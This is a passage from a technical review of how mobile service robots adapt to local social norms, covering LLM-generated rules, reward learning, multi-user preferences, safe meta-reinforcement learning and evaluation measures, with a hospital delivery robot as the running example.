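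A vision-language model first describes the scene in an image from the robot's camera, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether anybody is present. A language model uses this description and the user's request to write a rule, such as keeping further from people in the kitchen. It can also change or delete earlier rules. Each rule comes with an explanation, and users can read and edit the list. A second language model then selects the rules that apply to the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. Users cannot switch off the aims of reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and the first language model checks new requests for conflicts with them.

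The list of rules would be useful in any selection procedure. A nurse who reads that the robot keeps its distance "in bedrooms" can change this to "in bedrooms at night". Few nurses could correct a list of weights, and nobody could correct PEARL's $z$. The list can also include different rules for different settings, so the robot's weights can change when it moves from a bedroom to a kitchen.

Sethuraman and colleagues tested the language part with 24 people, who looked at pictures of indoor scenes and wrote down how they would want a robot to move there. The participants then rated the rules that two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2.1, had written from their requests. On a seven-point scale, they gave the rules 6.08 and 6.35 for being interpretable, and the explanations 5.29 and 5.88 for being understandable. Their ratings of the rules and explanations behind the final weights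 did not differ significantly between the models. No robot acted on these weights during the study, so the participants judged only descriptions of behaviour, and their ratings don't show whether they would like the way a robot moved in practice.

The researchers tested the conversion into numbers separately, on 27 scenes for which they had written the correct weights by hand. The average error was 0.10 for Mistral Large 2.1, 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.44 is nearly the difference between "medium" and "maximum".

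The researchers then ran the whole pipeline on a Toyota Human Support Robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each instruction. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, estimates the journey time by dividing the average path length by the average speed.

| Place | Instruction | Distance to people (m) | Speed (m/s) | Path (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
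| Office | None | 1.01 | 0.23 | 2.82 | 12 |
| Office | Keep away from people | 1.25 | 0.17 | 2.66 | 16 |
| Office | Go slowly near people | 1.07 | 0.09 | 2.83 | 31 |
| Kitchen | None | 1.42 | 0.24 | 3.26 | 14 |
| Kitchen | Keep away from people | 2.01 | 0.09 | 3.88 | 43 |
| Kitchen | Take the shortest path | 1.94 | 0.09 | 2.96 | 33 |
| Supermarket | None | 0.94 | 0.20 | 2.31 | 12 |
| Supermarket | Keep away from people | 1.23 | 0.12 | 3.28 | 27 |

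The robot followed every instruction. It kept 24 centimetres further from people in the office, 59 in the kitchen and 29 in the supermarket. When told to avoid fragile bottles in the supermarket, it stayed 1.06 metres away from them instead of 0.94. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the small gain to the narrow layout.

The instructions also had side effects. When the robot was told to keep away from people, it slowed down in all three places, and in the kitchen its speed fell by more than half. When it was told to take the shortest path, its path became 9% shorter, but it drove so slowly that the journey probably took more than twice as long. It also kept almost as far from people as when it was told to avoid them. Sethuraman and colleagues do not explain this result. Someone who asked for an efficient robot would reasonably conclude that it had misunderstood, and would only find out by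 watching it.

The pipeline is also slow. On the robot, describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 seconds, and producing the weights 3.3 seconds. The policy keeps driving the robot with the old weights in the meantime, but if somebody steps into view, new weights arrive about 13 seconds later. At its normal speed in the supermarket, the robot would cover 2.6 metres in that time, which is more than the whole test route. The weights can therefore reflect the kind of room and who is usually in it, but the policy has to deal with anyone who appears suddenly.

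Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the pipeline may fail if a model's output includes a person who isn't there or omits one who is, since the weights would then change unexpectedly. The risk is considerable because Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they chose for describing scenes, found only 53.6% of the objects in 70 test images, though it named the type of room correctly in 98.6% of them. They suggest having several models check each other's output.

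All of these language models are now old, and the paper calls its comparison of vision-language models a snapshot. Newer models would probably describe scenes and choose weights more accurately. But if the side effects on speed come from the policy, newer models would not fix them, because the policy can only produce the combinations of speed and distance that it learned in training.

### When the same distance matters more

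Sethuraman's pipeline gives the robot new weights when the scene changes. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that people's priorities often stay the same, but how much a feature matters changes. For example, the owner of a kitchen robot arm cares equally about safety whatever the stove's temperature, but the arm can pass over a cold stove, should keep some distance from a warm one, and must stay well away from a hot one.

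They therefore put an extra function between each feature and the reward. If $\phi_i(s)$ is a feature such as closeness to the stove, the *calibrated feature* $\phi'_i$ also depends on the rest of the state, including the stove's temperature. In the linear case, the reward is

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i \, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

Suppose a delivery robot is penalized for getting close to a patient, and the penalty is its calibrated closeness times a weight of 0.6, whatever it is carrying. The robot passes a patient with an uncalibrated closeness of 0.5. If it is carrying hot soup, the calibrated closeness might stay at 0.5, for a penalty of 0.3. If it is carrying clean towels, the calibrated closeness might be 0.1, for a penalty of 0.06.

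For a single reward function, lowering the weight to 0.12 for towels would have the same effect. The separation becomes useful when the designer changes something else. If the ward later wants faster deliveries, for example, the designer can adjust the weights, and what the robot has learned about soup and towels still applies. Similarly, a care home and an office might share one set of weights if a metre from a frail resident counted for more than a metre from an office worker.

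To learn a calibrated feature, the program shows people two states and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature alone. People can also answer that there is no difference, as when the stove is off in both states and the distance to it should not matter. The program fits these answers with the Bradley-Terry model, then learns the weights from ordinary preference queries.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of another method, which learned a shared representation from many tasks, with a tenth as many preference queries. With only 5 to 10 queries, their method was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude 100 earlier queries for each feature, though the other method used the same number in its own preparation. Their method worked less well when temperature or fullness could take any value. Randomly chosen queries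 missed important cases, and the learned features did not fully ignore the distance to a stove that was off.

Twelve people then taught the program how far a robot arm should keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. They rated the result higher after 50 questions than after 25, and further questions helped little. At 50 questions per feature, a designer with five features would need 250 answers before learning any weights. That is a lot for one ward, but it may be reasonable if many wards can use the same features.

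Demonstrations avoid the need for questions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes good behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, learn a separate reward function for each norm, together with an activation function that determines how much each norm counts at the moment:

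$$R(s, c) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \alpha_k(s, c)\, R_k(s)$$

Here $R_0$ is the reward for the errand, each other $R_k$ is the reward for following a norm, and $c$ stands for circumstances the robot cannot influence. The activations $\alpha_k$ sum to 1. For a household robot, the privacy norm should have a high activation at the door of a bathroom that may be occupied and a low one at the kitchen door.

This division saves a lot of computation. In one of their simulations, a robot waiter heads for the kitchen but has to serve guests who want something and avoid those who don't. With five guests, there are 32 combinations of wishes. Including these combinations in the state would give the planner 32 times as many states. Because computation grows with the square of the number of states, planning would take 1,024 times as much computation as it does with a single reward function. Using one reward function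 per guest and one for the errand takes only about six times as much.

The simulated waiter learned to behave much like the expert. So did a supply car that had to help a marathon runner who stopped for a break and stay out of the way of one who kept running. But the expert was a program that supplied up to 500 faultless demonstrations. Nurses could not easily provide that many, and they might disagree about what a good demonstration is.

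### Treating a written reward as evidence

Suppose a robot's reward function works well in an office, and the robot then moves to a ward with beds. The office had no beds, so the designer never thought about them, and a robot that takes the reward function literally would treat passing close to one as harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the environment the designer had in mind.

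Their assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in that environment. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights and $w^*$ the weights the designer really wants, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot collects in the original environment when it follows the written weights, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. In the office, the robot collects none of the "closeness to beds" feature, so that entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0 and the true weight for beds drops out of the formula. The written reward function therefore contains no information about that weight, even if the designer entered 0 for it, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before.

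The robot can then plan for the worst case among the plausible reward functions. Suppose a short route past a bed is worth 3 points if beds don't matter and 1.5 points if they do, and a detour is worth 2 points either way. If both possibilities are equally likely, the short route has the higher average, at 2.25. But its worst case is 1.5, so a robot planning for the worst case would take the detour.

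Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. A robot that took the reward function literally often drove into the lava, while one that combined their inference with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. The combined method worked even when the robot had no lava detector, though less well when the robot first had to classify every square as a familiar type of ground.

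The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. In the paper's example, it would also stay away from a large pot of gold. On a ward, it might refuse to use a new lift. According to the paper, the robot will probably need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which brings the method back to the selection procedure. On the new ward, it would be sensible to ask about beds first.

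Their method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random. Booth and colleagues' study suggests that some are systematic, because experts tend to judge one action at a time. The inference is slow too, because the program has to work out the best behaviour under many possible reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention meta-learning as a possible remedy. A policy that already adapts to any reward function in a family could produce these behaviours almost immediately. This may be one of the better uses for the kind of policy Ballou and colleagues trained.

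Writing a separate reward function for each environment can be easier than writing one for all of them. With a single function, a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment may spoil it in another, so the designer has to keep revising it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that infers a common reward function that explains the separate ones. In user studies with simulated grids and a robot arm, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single one. The shortfall in reward in new environments, measured against the best possible behaviour, was also 69.8% smaller.

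In the grid study, the researchers showed 30 participants the correct route and asked them to find weights that produced it. The study therefore tested whether people can express an aim in weights, not whether they know what they want. The method also assumes that one true reward function exists for all the environments. This may hold for several corridors on the same ward, but applying the method to a care home and an office would average away the difference between them that the designer wants to keep.

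### Whose judgement counts

The methods so far mostly assume each setting has one right answer, but Forsey-Smerek's participants did not agree on one. Six of the twelve had much the same preference for the distance between a sharp utensil and a person, and the other six had five different variants of it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different.

People also disagree about how robots should behave in corridors. *Look Further* (2026) studied a delivery robot in a residential building. When the robot came straight towards them, participants significantly preferred one avoidance behaviour to the usual short-range reactions. But some wanted the robot to keep moving smoothly without evading early, and stepped aside for it themselves.

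Pooling people's answers to preference queries can hide such disagreement. Imagine that three nurses always prefer a brisk robot and two patients always prefer a slow one. If a program pools their answers, the brisk robot wins 60% of the comparisons, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a utility difference of about 0.4. The result would be the same if all five people were nearly indifferent, even though the brisk robot would then hardly bother anyone instead of bothering the two patients a lot. Dance and Choi pooled answers in this way, and suggest that a better model would allow for differences between participants.

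Sethuraman's pipeline settles disputes another way, by having the language model replace an existing rule with any new request that contradicts it. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but on a ward it lets one person's request override another's. A nurse who asked for a faster robot in the morning may not learn why it is slow again in the afternoon. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the robot should ask users about such conflicts instead of letting the model decide.

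*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) makes conflicts explicit, such as when one user likes an option that another dislikes. Users give arguments for their preferences, and an algorithm uses these to select a winner. Asking for reasons seems right for a hospital, where "I need to get a bed through here" should count for more than "I'm in a hurry". But somebody has to decide how strong each kind of reason is, and people who argue well may have an advantage over those who are too ill to argue.

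A designer could also give different people different policies. A single policy for everybody neglects minorities, but a policy for each person requires more answers than most people will give and leaves the operator with many policies to check for safety. As a compromise, PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), sorts users into a few groups. It assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains their answers, then refits each group's reward function to its members' answers, and repeats. Answers from outside the group also count a little, so that a small group's reward function isn't based on very few answers.

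The researchers tested PREC on 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of a walking or running robot as good or bad. With three or five groups, users were better off on average than with a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The separate policies did worse because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn one user's reward function reliably. These results largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Each simulated user was a program with three fixed weights, and PREC has not yet been tested with real people or a physical robot.

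Kim and colleagues measured success by the average utility of all users, the average utility of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone does very badly. PREC did well on all three measures in their tests, but on a ward the best reward function may depend on which measure is used. The utilities in this example are invented, and the fifth column gives the utility of the worst-off group.

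| Reward function | Patients | Staff | Visitors | Worst-off | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The brisk robot has the higher average, and the cautious one does better on the other two measures. More preference queries cannot settle which measure is right, because that depends on how much the hospital is willing to burden one group to benefit another. It is also doubtful that the utilities can be compared at all, since a patient's 0.30 and a nurse's 0.90 have no common unit.

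Separate policies would help if the groups used the robot at different times or in different rooms. The exoskeletons and mobility aids that Kim and colleagues have in mind usually have one user at a time. But a delivery robot in a corridor may meet a patient, a nurse and a visitor at once. It can pass them at only one speed, so the hospital has to choose a compromise. It could reasonably set firm limits to protect the people who could be harmed most, such as a minimum distance from patients, and use the answers of everyone who uses the corridor to decide the rest.

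The result also depends on who answers. *Walking with Robots* found that passengers at an airport could mostly walk past the robots unhindered, but only because cleaning staff did a large amount of work that nobody noticed. Passengers surveyed about the robots' behaviour would not have taken that work into account. In a hospital, by contrast, staff are there every day and can watch videos between tasks, while patients may be asleep, confused or about to go home, so a program that learns from whoever is available may mostly learn what staff want.

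## Where adaptation fails and how to limit the harm

A meta-trained robot may behave badly when it adapts to a reward function, even one that everyone who uses a ward's corridor has agreed on. The most obvious case is when its training never covered the norm that people now want.

### Norms outside the task family

Suppose a hospital canteen wants the delivery robot to queue. None of Ballou's five navigation components scores queueing, so no training task rewarded the robot for waiting its turn. The encoder will still produce a $z$ from the 200 adaptation steps, because it produces one from any set of transitions. If the new reward function penalises cutting in front of waiting people, the low rewards will come from steps near people, and the encoder may well produce a $z$ that represents something like a high social weight. The robot would then avoid the queue and never be served.

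The designer can't detect this mistake from the estimate, because every transition narrows the product of Gaussians even if no value of $z$ fits the rewards. The designer can instead search for weights on the five known components that reproduce the recorded rewards. If the reward function belongs to Ballou's navigation family, some set of weights will reproduce them exactly, so a large error with the best weights means that the function lies outside the family. This check is most useful when the rewards are a nurse's scores, because the nurse may have been penalising queue-jumping without anyone realising it.

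Researchers rarely measure how much meta-RL loses on such tasks, because they usually draw the test tasks from the training family, as Ballou and colleagues did. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares PEARL with plain fine-tuning, which continues ordinary RL from an already trained policy. In the test, a simulated car merged into motorway traffic of varying speed and density, and the new traffic came from the same range as the training traffic. After one run in new traffic, PEARL crashed in 0.9% of merges and the fine-tuned policy in 14.8%. After five runs, PEARL hardly ever crashed, while the fine-tuned policy still crashed in 13.7%. For a norm outside the training family, however, fine-tuning has the advantage that it can change every weight in the policy network, whereas PEARL can change only $z$.

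The drawback of fine-tuning is that a robot may forget how to navigate while it learns the local custom. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, avoid this by keeping the original policy fixed. Their base policy is a diffusion model that turns the current state $s_t$ and some random noise $w_t$ into a velocity. It learned from successful runs of three RL policies, whose rewards covered only avoiding people and reaching the goal. In the new setting, the researchers train a second policy, $\pi^w$, that only chooses the noise:

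$$w_t \sim \pi^w(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t, w_t)$$

Suppose a noise value of −1 makes the robot pass people on the left and 1 makes it pass on the right. To learn a keep-left rule, the second policy only has to learn to choose −1. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead explore by changing the velocity at random, and some of those changes would steer the robot into people.

In a simulated corridor with five pedestrians, Nagahisa and colleagues taught the robot to keep left, keep right, or stay within a permitted strip of floor, all rules that the base policy had ignored. The robot learned to follow them with almost no drop in how often it reached its goal, while two other methods reached the goal much less often during at least part of their training. The researchers then repeated the keep-left and keep-right experiments on a physical robot, which drove around a real room and avoided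 virtual pedestrians.

Learning on the physical robot took 500 episodes. If these lasted up to 30 seconds, as in the simulation, the robot may have needed as much as four hours and 60,000 steps, compared with Ballou's 200 steps. The base policy must also already be capable of the new behaviour. It could pass people on either side, but if it never stands in line behind anyone, changing the noise will not make it queue. For the canteen, it is probably more reliable to add a queueing component to the task family and repeat the meta-training in simulation.

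### Bad behaviour before the robot has adapted

The robot can also violate a norm within the family, because during its adaptation steps it acts on a $z$ drawn at random from the prior. That $z$ might represent an office where nobody minds a robot brushing past. PEARL's objective scores the policy only when it uses a $z$ estimated from the task's own data, so it doesn't directly reward good behavior before the robot has collected that data.

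Wen and colleagues found that this can be dangerous. Before adapting, PEARL crashed in 27% of the motorway merges, more often than the fine-tuned policy (15%) or MAML (19%). On a simulated two-legged walker, PEARL's rate of falls and other unhealthy poses was 61% before adaptation, but only 3% after a single run. Their remedy, PEARL+, adds the return under a random $z$ to the training objective:

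$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[R(\tau, z)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight given to behaviour before adaptation. A second critic estimates the returns from before adaptation, so the original critic and the encoder can keep learning about behaviour after adaptation. The table gives the merging crash rates for different values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Crashes before adaptation | Crashes after adaptation |
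|---|---|---|
| 0 (PEARL) | 37.5% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 35.0% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | about 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 5 | about 0% | 11.8% |

With $\alpha$ set to 5, the policy failed to adapt, probably because it had learned a single compromise behavior for all traffic. Wen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ to 0.1. They call a policy safe before adaptation if it crashes in no more than 0.1% of runs. It is unclear whether PEARL+ meets this standard, because the paper's main results give a crash rate of 0.04% for merging, while two other tables give 0.86% and 2.5%. PEARL+ improves greatly on PEARL in all three tables.

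The added term rewards a good average over the training tasks, even if the robot is incautious in some of them. In the earlier delivery robot example, the short route was better in the office and the detour was better in the care home. If half the training tasks are offices, the short route's return averages 1.80, below the detour's 2.26, so the robot should start with the detour. If more than about 64% are offices, the short route has the higher average, and the robot would pass close to residents on its first day in the care home.

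A designer could avoid this by choosing the first $z$ instead of drawing it at random. A robot that has already adapted to a care home could reuse the $z$ from there for its 200 steps on any new ward. But the encoder needs informative transitions, and a robot that keeps far from everyone may learn little about how much close passes matter. If code can calculate rewards for stored data, the robot may not need the 200 steps.

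### What safe meta-RL guarantees

A hospital may want more than a low average crash rate. In safe meta-RL, each task has a reward function and a safety limit, such as a maximum number of close passes. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provable guarantees for this problem, but it bounded violations only on average over tasks. A robot could therefore exceed the limit on one ward and make up for it on others. The bounds improve as the tasks become more alike.

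Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy a robot uses during adaptation stays within the limit for its task. Each adaptation step also improves the return, or at least does not reduce it. In simplified form, with one kind of cost, the step is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

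Here $A$ is how much more return an action brings than the old policy's average, $A_c$ is how much more cost it brings, and $\eta$ keeps the change small. The multiplier $u$ rises until the new policy stays within the limit. Suppose squeezing past a trolley has $A = 1$ and $A_c = 0.5$, with $\eta = 0.5$. Its relative probability is multiplied by 2.7 when $u = 1$, but falls to about a seventh of its old value when $u = 4$.

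The guarantee requires a starting policy that already respects the limit of every task in the family. If the starting policy meets every limit strictly, the proof compares the adapted policy only with the best policy under a tighter limit, so the robot may be more cautious than necessary. Relaxing the requirement can bring the adapted policy closer to the true optimum, but the policy may then exceed its limit by a bounded amount. Xu and Zhu tested the method on simulated walking robots and simple collision-avoidance tasks, without people.

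*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) states that Xu and Zhu's guarantee also assumes that the test task is known. On a ward, the designer knows the reward function but not how people there move, and $A$ and $A_c$ depend on both.

Ni and Kamgarpour drop this assumption. During training, their method learns one policy $\pi_s$ that is safe on every task, and a collection of policies that each do well on some task. In the new setting, the robot starts with $\pi_s$ and gradually mixes in a promising candidate $\pi_l$:

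$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises as the evidence builds. If the rewards or costs differ too much from those predicted in training, the robot discards the candidate and tries another. With high probability, every mixture stays within the limit.

To carry out a mixture, the robot picks one of the two policies at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Suppose the limit is an average of one close pass per run, and that $\pi_s$ causes 0.5 per run and $\pi_l$ causes 3. If the robot picks $\pi_l$ with probability $\alpha = 0.2$, the mixture meets the limit exactly, but one run in five has three close passes.

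The method also needs a single policy that is safe everywhere. If some wards require robots to keep left and others to keep right, such a policy may not exist. Even parking in the corridor could get in the way during an emergency. The new task must come from the training distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a norm outside the family. The collection of policies must include one that is close to optimal for almost any task. If tasks are spread evenly over four free weights, as they may be in Ballou's navigation family, halving the tolerated difference between tasks multiplies the number of policies needed by about 16. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit in such cases. Their experiment used a grid world.

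Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, want the robot to be safe at every step, not only on average, and combine a PEARL-style encoder with a safety critic that learns from

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\, g(s)\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_h(s',a')\big]$$

where $g$ is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. A robot that stays safe forever has a value of 1. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a first violation 200 steps ahead gives a value of 0.87, and one 50 steps ahead gives about 0.4. If the value of an intended action falls below a threshold, a second policy, trained only for safety, takes over. This filter operates from the first adaptation step.

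On a simulated running robot with a speed limit of 1.5 and target speeds of up to 3, Li and colleagues' method kept violations near zero. PEARL often broke the limit, and a version of PEARL with a constraint on expected cost sometimes did. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with Xu and Zhu's or two similar ones because they could not get those methods to perform well with the available data.

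These results are the most relevant to a robot that uses PEARL, but they come from one kind of simulated robot with the same speed limit in every task. On a ward, the safe distance may depend on the setting, so the safety critic would need a good $z$ to judge an action, but at the start $z$ is random. The theory also assumes exact values and beliefs, while the working system uses neural networks that can be wrong. A speed limit built into the motor controller is cruder, but it doesn't depend on $z$ or on a critic's estimate.

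### People who move differently

Ballou's tasks differ only in their reward functions, but real settings can also differ in how people move. People in an office may step aside for a robot, while patients on crutches may not. A robot that learned in simulation that people usually make way could misjudge a gap near such patients, even with the right reward function. PEARL's encoder receives the next state in every transition, so it could in principle learn to recognise how people move. But it is unlikely to learn this unless their movements vary between training tasks.

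In Shin and colleagues' simulated restaurant, each task combined one of eight table layouts with one of 15 patterns of movement. After two practice runs on an unseen task, PEARL avoided collisions 99% of the time but reached its goal without a collision in only 36% of tasks. It usually made long detours around crowded areas. Shin and colleagues' version, which lets a planner take over in some difficult moments during training, succeeded in 92% of tasks. When the robot had to adapt within a single run, success fell to 25% for PEARL and 83% for their version.

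The planner predicts people's next steps from their last ten, so it can show the policy how to get through gaps that PEARL would avoid. Results were best when the planner took over in 20% of the difficult moments. When it always took over, the success rate fell to 35%, apparently because the policy had few chances to try better actions.

Tests with recorded pedestrians on a pavement were harder. PEARL succeeded in 3% of runs, the planner alone in 48%, and the combination in 67%. These figures are rough because there were only six test tasks, all from the same six-minute video, but they suggest that PEARL can respond to unfamiliar movement by becoming so cautious that it is useless. Anyone looking only at a low collision rate would miss this.

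Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use ordinary RL and have the robot track how wrong its predictions are. For each person nearby, the robot predicts the next few positions and draws a circle around each one. In simplified form, the radius $\hat\delta$ of a circle changes by the rule

$$\hat\delta_t = \hat\delta_{t-1} + \kappa\,(e_t - m)$$

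where $e_t$ is 1 if the person turned out to be outside the circle and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the share of misses the designer accepts, and $\kappa$ sets the speed of change. With $m = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, a radius of 30 centimetres shrinks by half a centimetre after a correct prediction and grows by 4.5 centimetres after a miss. The robot thus gives erratic people more room within a few steps, without any change to its policy. The policy receives the radii as input, and training limits how far the robot may intrude into the circles.

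The researchers trained the robot in a simulated crowd of 20 people and then changed how the crowd moved. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Crowd | Ordinary RL | With radii as input | With radii and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| One person in five may move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| People walk in tight groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |
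| People follow a social force model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Information about uncertainty helped the robot, but limiting its intrusions usually helped more. With the full method, the robot still collided more than four times as often among fast walkers as in its training crowd. It also took 17.5 seconds to cross that crowd, compared with 12.9 seconds with ordinary RL.

In the last row, all the learned policies did better when pedestrians followed a social force model, even though the policies had trained with a different pedestrian model. Ballou's simulated people also follow a social force model, so the simulation behind those results may be relatively easy.

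### What the robot cannot sense

Yao's circles protect only the people the robot detects. Yao and colleagues list missed detections among their method's limitations and note that their laser scanner is sensitive to lighting. Shin and colleagues assume that the robot can track everyone accurately and leave partial observation to future work. Better sensors are the natural remedy for missed detections, and Yao and colleagues plan to add cameras and a faster scanner.

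Better sensors may not be enough when a norm depends on who someone is. Suppose the penalty for a close pass is 2 for a patient and 0.2 for a member of staff, and the robot cannot tell them apart. If the person ahead is a patient with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $0.2 + 1.8p$. In the earlier example, the detour becomes better at a penalty of about 0.84, so the robot should take it whenever $p$ is above 0.36. It would therefore make needless detours around all staff on a ward where half the people are patients, and pass close to every patient on a ward where only a quarter are.

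More adaptation does not help. Suppose nurses label the recordings from the 200 steps, so that the program can calculate the right reward for each step. Each of the 100 transitions near patients gives an estimate of −1 for $z$, and each of the 100 near staff gives an estimate of 1. If the estimates are equally precise, PEARL combines them into a $z$ of 0 with a very small variance, so the robot would confidently follow a halfway reward function that suits neither group.

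The hospital has to supply the missing information another way. Staff could wear tags that the robot can read, and the robot could treat everyone without a tag as a patient. This seems less intrusive than tagging patients. A map could also mark the rooms where patients sleep. If neither is possible, the designer should write the norm in terms of what the robot can sense, such as keeping extra distance from anyone in a bed or a wheelchair, and accept some unnecessary detours.

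### Following the wrong reward function

Adaptation finds behaviour that scores well under the given reward function, but it doesn't check whether that function matches what people want. A robot that adapts in 200 steps therefore adapts to a mistaken reward function just as quickly. But a mistaken weight is also quick to correct, because staff soon see its effect and the designer can try another value in the same session.

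A mistake in a component is harder to correct. As printed, the formula for Ballou's velocity component may reward the robot for reversing at full speed in front of people. If the simulation has this flaw, all 100 training reward functions share it, and the policy may have learned to exploit it before the robot reaches a ward. The designer could set the component's weight to 0, but that would also remove the rule against rushing at people. Correcting the flaw properly requires changing the formula and repeating the meta-training.

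Rare mistakes also take a long time to notice, however fast the robot adapts. If a fault appears in one in 200 journeys, someone who watches 20 journeys has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

The experiments of Nagahisa and colleagues show how a robot can earn a higher reward while behaving worse. Their reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, which ends the run, and −0.25 for breaking the local rule. If the rule's penalty applies at every quarter-second step, as the formula suggests, one second on the wrong side of the corridor cancels the reward for arriving, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same as for a single step on the wrong side.

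On the physical robot, a rival method called Policy Decorator earned a higher return than Nagahisa and colleagues' method. Policy Decorator learns corrections to the base policy's actions, so it can depart further from that policy. Under the keep-left rule, Policy Decorator's success rate dropped substantially during training, and its journeys took longer under both rules. Nagahisa and colleagues had warned that a strong penalty for breaking a social rule could have this effect. Their method largely kept its success rate because it could choose only among the actions of a policy trained to avoid people and reach the goal.

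A hospital could divide the work in the same way, using a fixed base policy for collision avoidance and adapting only to local customs. A badly chosen reward function could then make the robot rude or slow, but would be less likely to make it dangerous. Any fault in the base policy would affect the robot in every ward, so that policy would need the most thorough testing.

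## Testing robots' social behaviour with people

A robot can get a high return on a ward and still annoy the staff, because the return only measures how well the robot follows its reward function. In the earlier delivery example, if the designer installed the office's reward function in the care home by mistake, the robot would pass close to residents and score 3.41. With the care home's reward function, it would keep its distance and score only 2.26.

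Returns like those in Ballou and colleagues' simulations can't show whether a reward function suits a setting. Testing this requires a measure that doesn't depend on the reward function, preferably the opinions of people who have encountered the robot.

### Common measures and what they miss

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals without worsening the experience of those around it, and may even improve it. They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell what the robot is trying to do), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative to resolve problems, and suiting the behaviour to the situation. In their scheme, the situation determines how much each of the other seven principles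 counts, much as weights determine how much each term counts in a reward function. For example, a robot that brings a doctor an emergency drug can be less polite than usual. They therefore want researchers to evaluate a robot for the setting where it will work.

Researchers often measure how long a robot intrudes on people's personal space, but the result depends on the distance they set as the limit. Francis and colleagues illustrate personal space with an "intimate" distance of 0.45 metres and a "personal" distance of 1.2 metres. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) count only the time a robot spends within 0.25 metres of somebody. A robot that passed every patient at 0.3 metres would score perfectly with their limit but very poorly with either of the other two. A fixed limit can also be wrong for the setting, since people in the *ACME* recordings left less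 room at their sides in corridors than in open areas.

Time to goal is easy to record, but a robot may be fast only because people jump out of its way. It may also avoid every intrusion by getting nowhere. In one of Fang's scenes, a robot trained with RL never came between a photographer and the person posing, but it failed to reach its goal within 90 seconds in any of its three runs. Time to goal and intrusions therefore have to be read together, and even then they leave out how the robot hinders other people. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 measures, from collisions to the smoothness of the robot's motion, but none for how long the robot holds other people up, which was the porters' main complaint in the Danish hospital basement.

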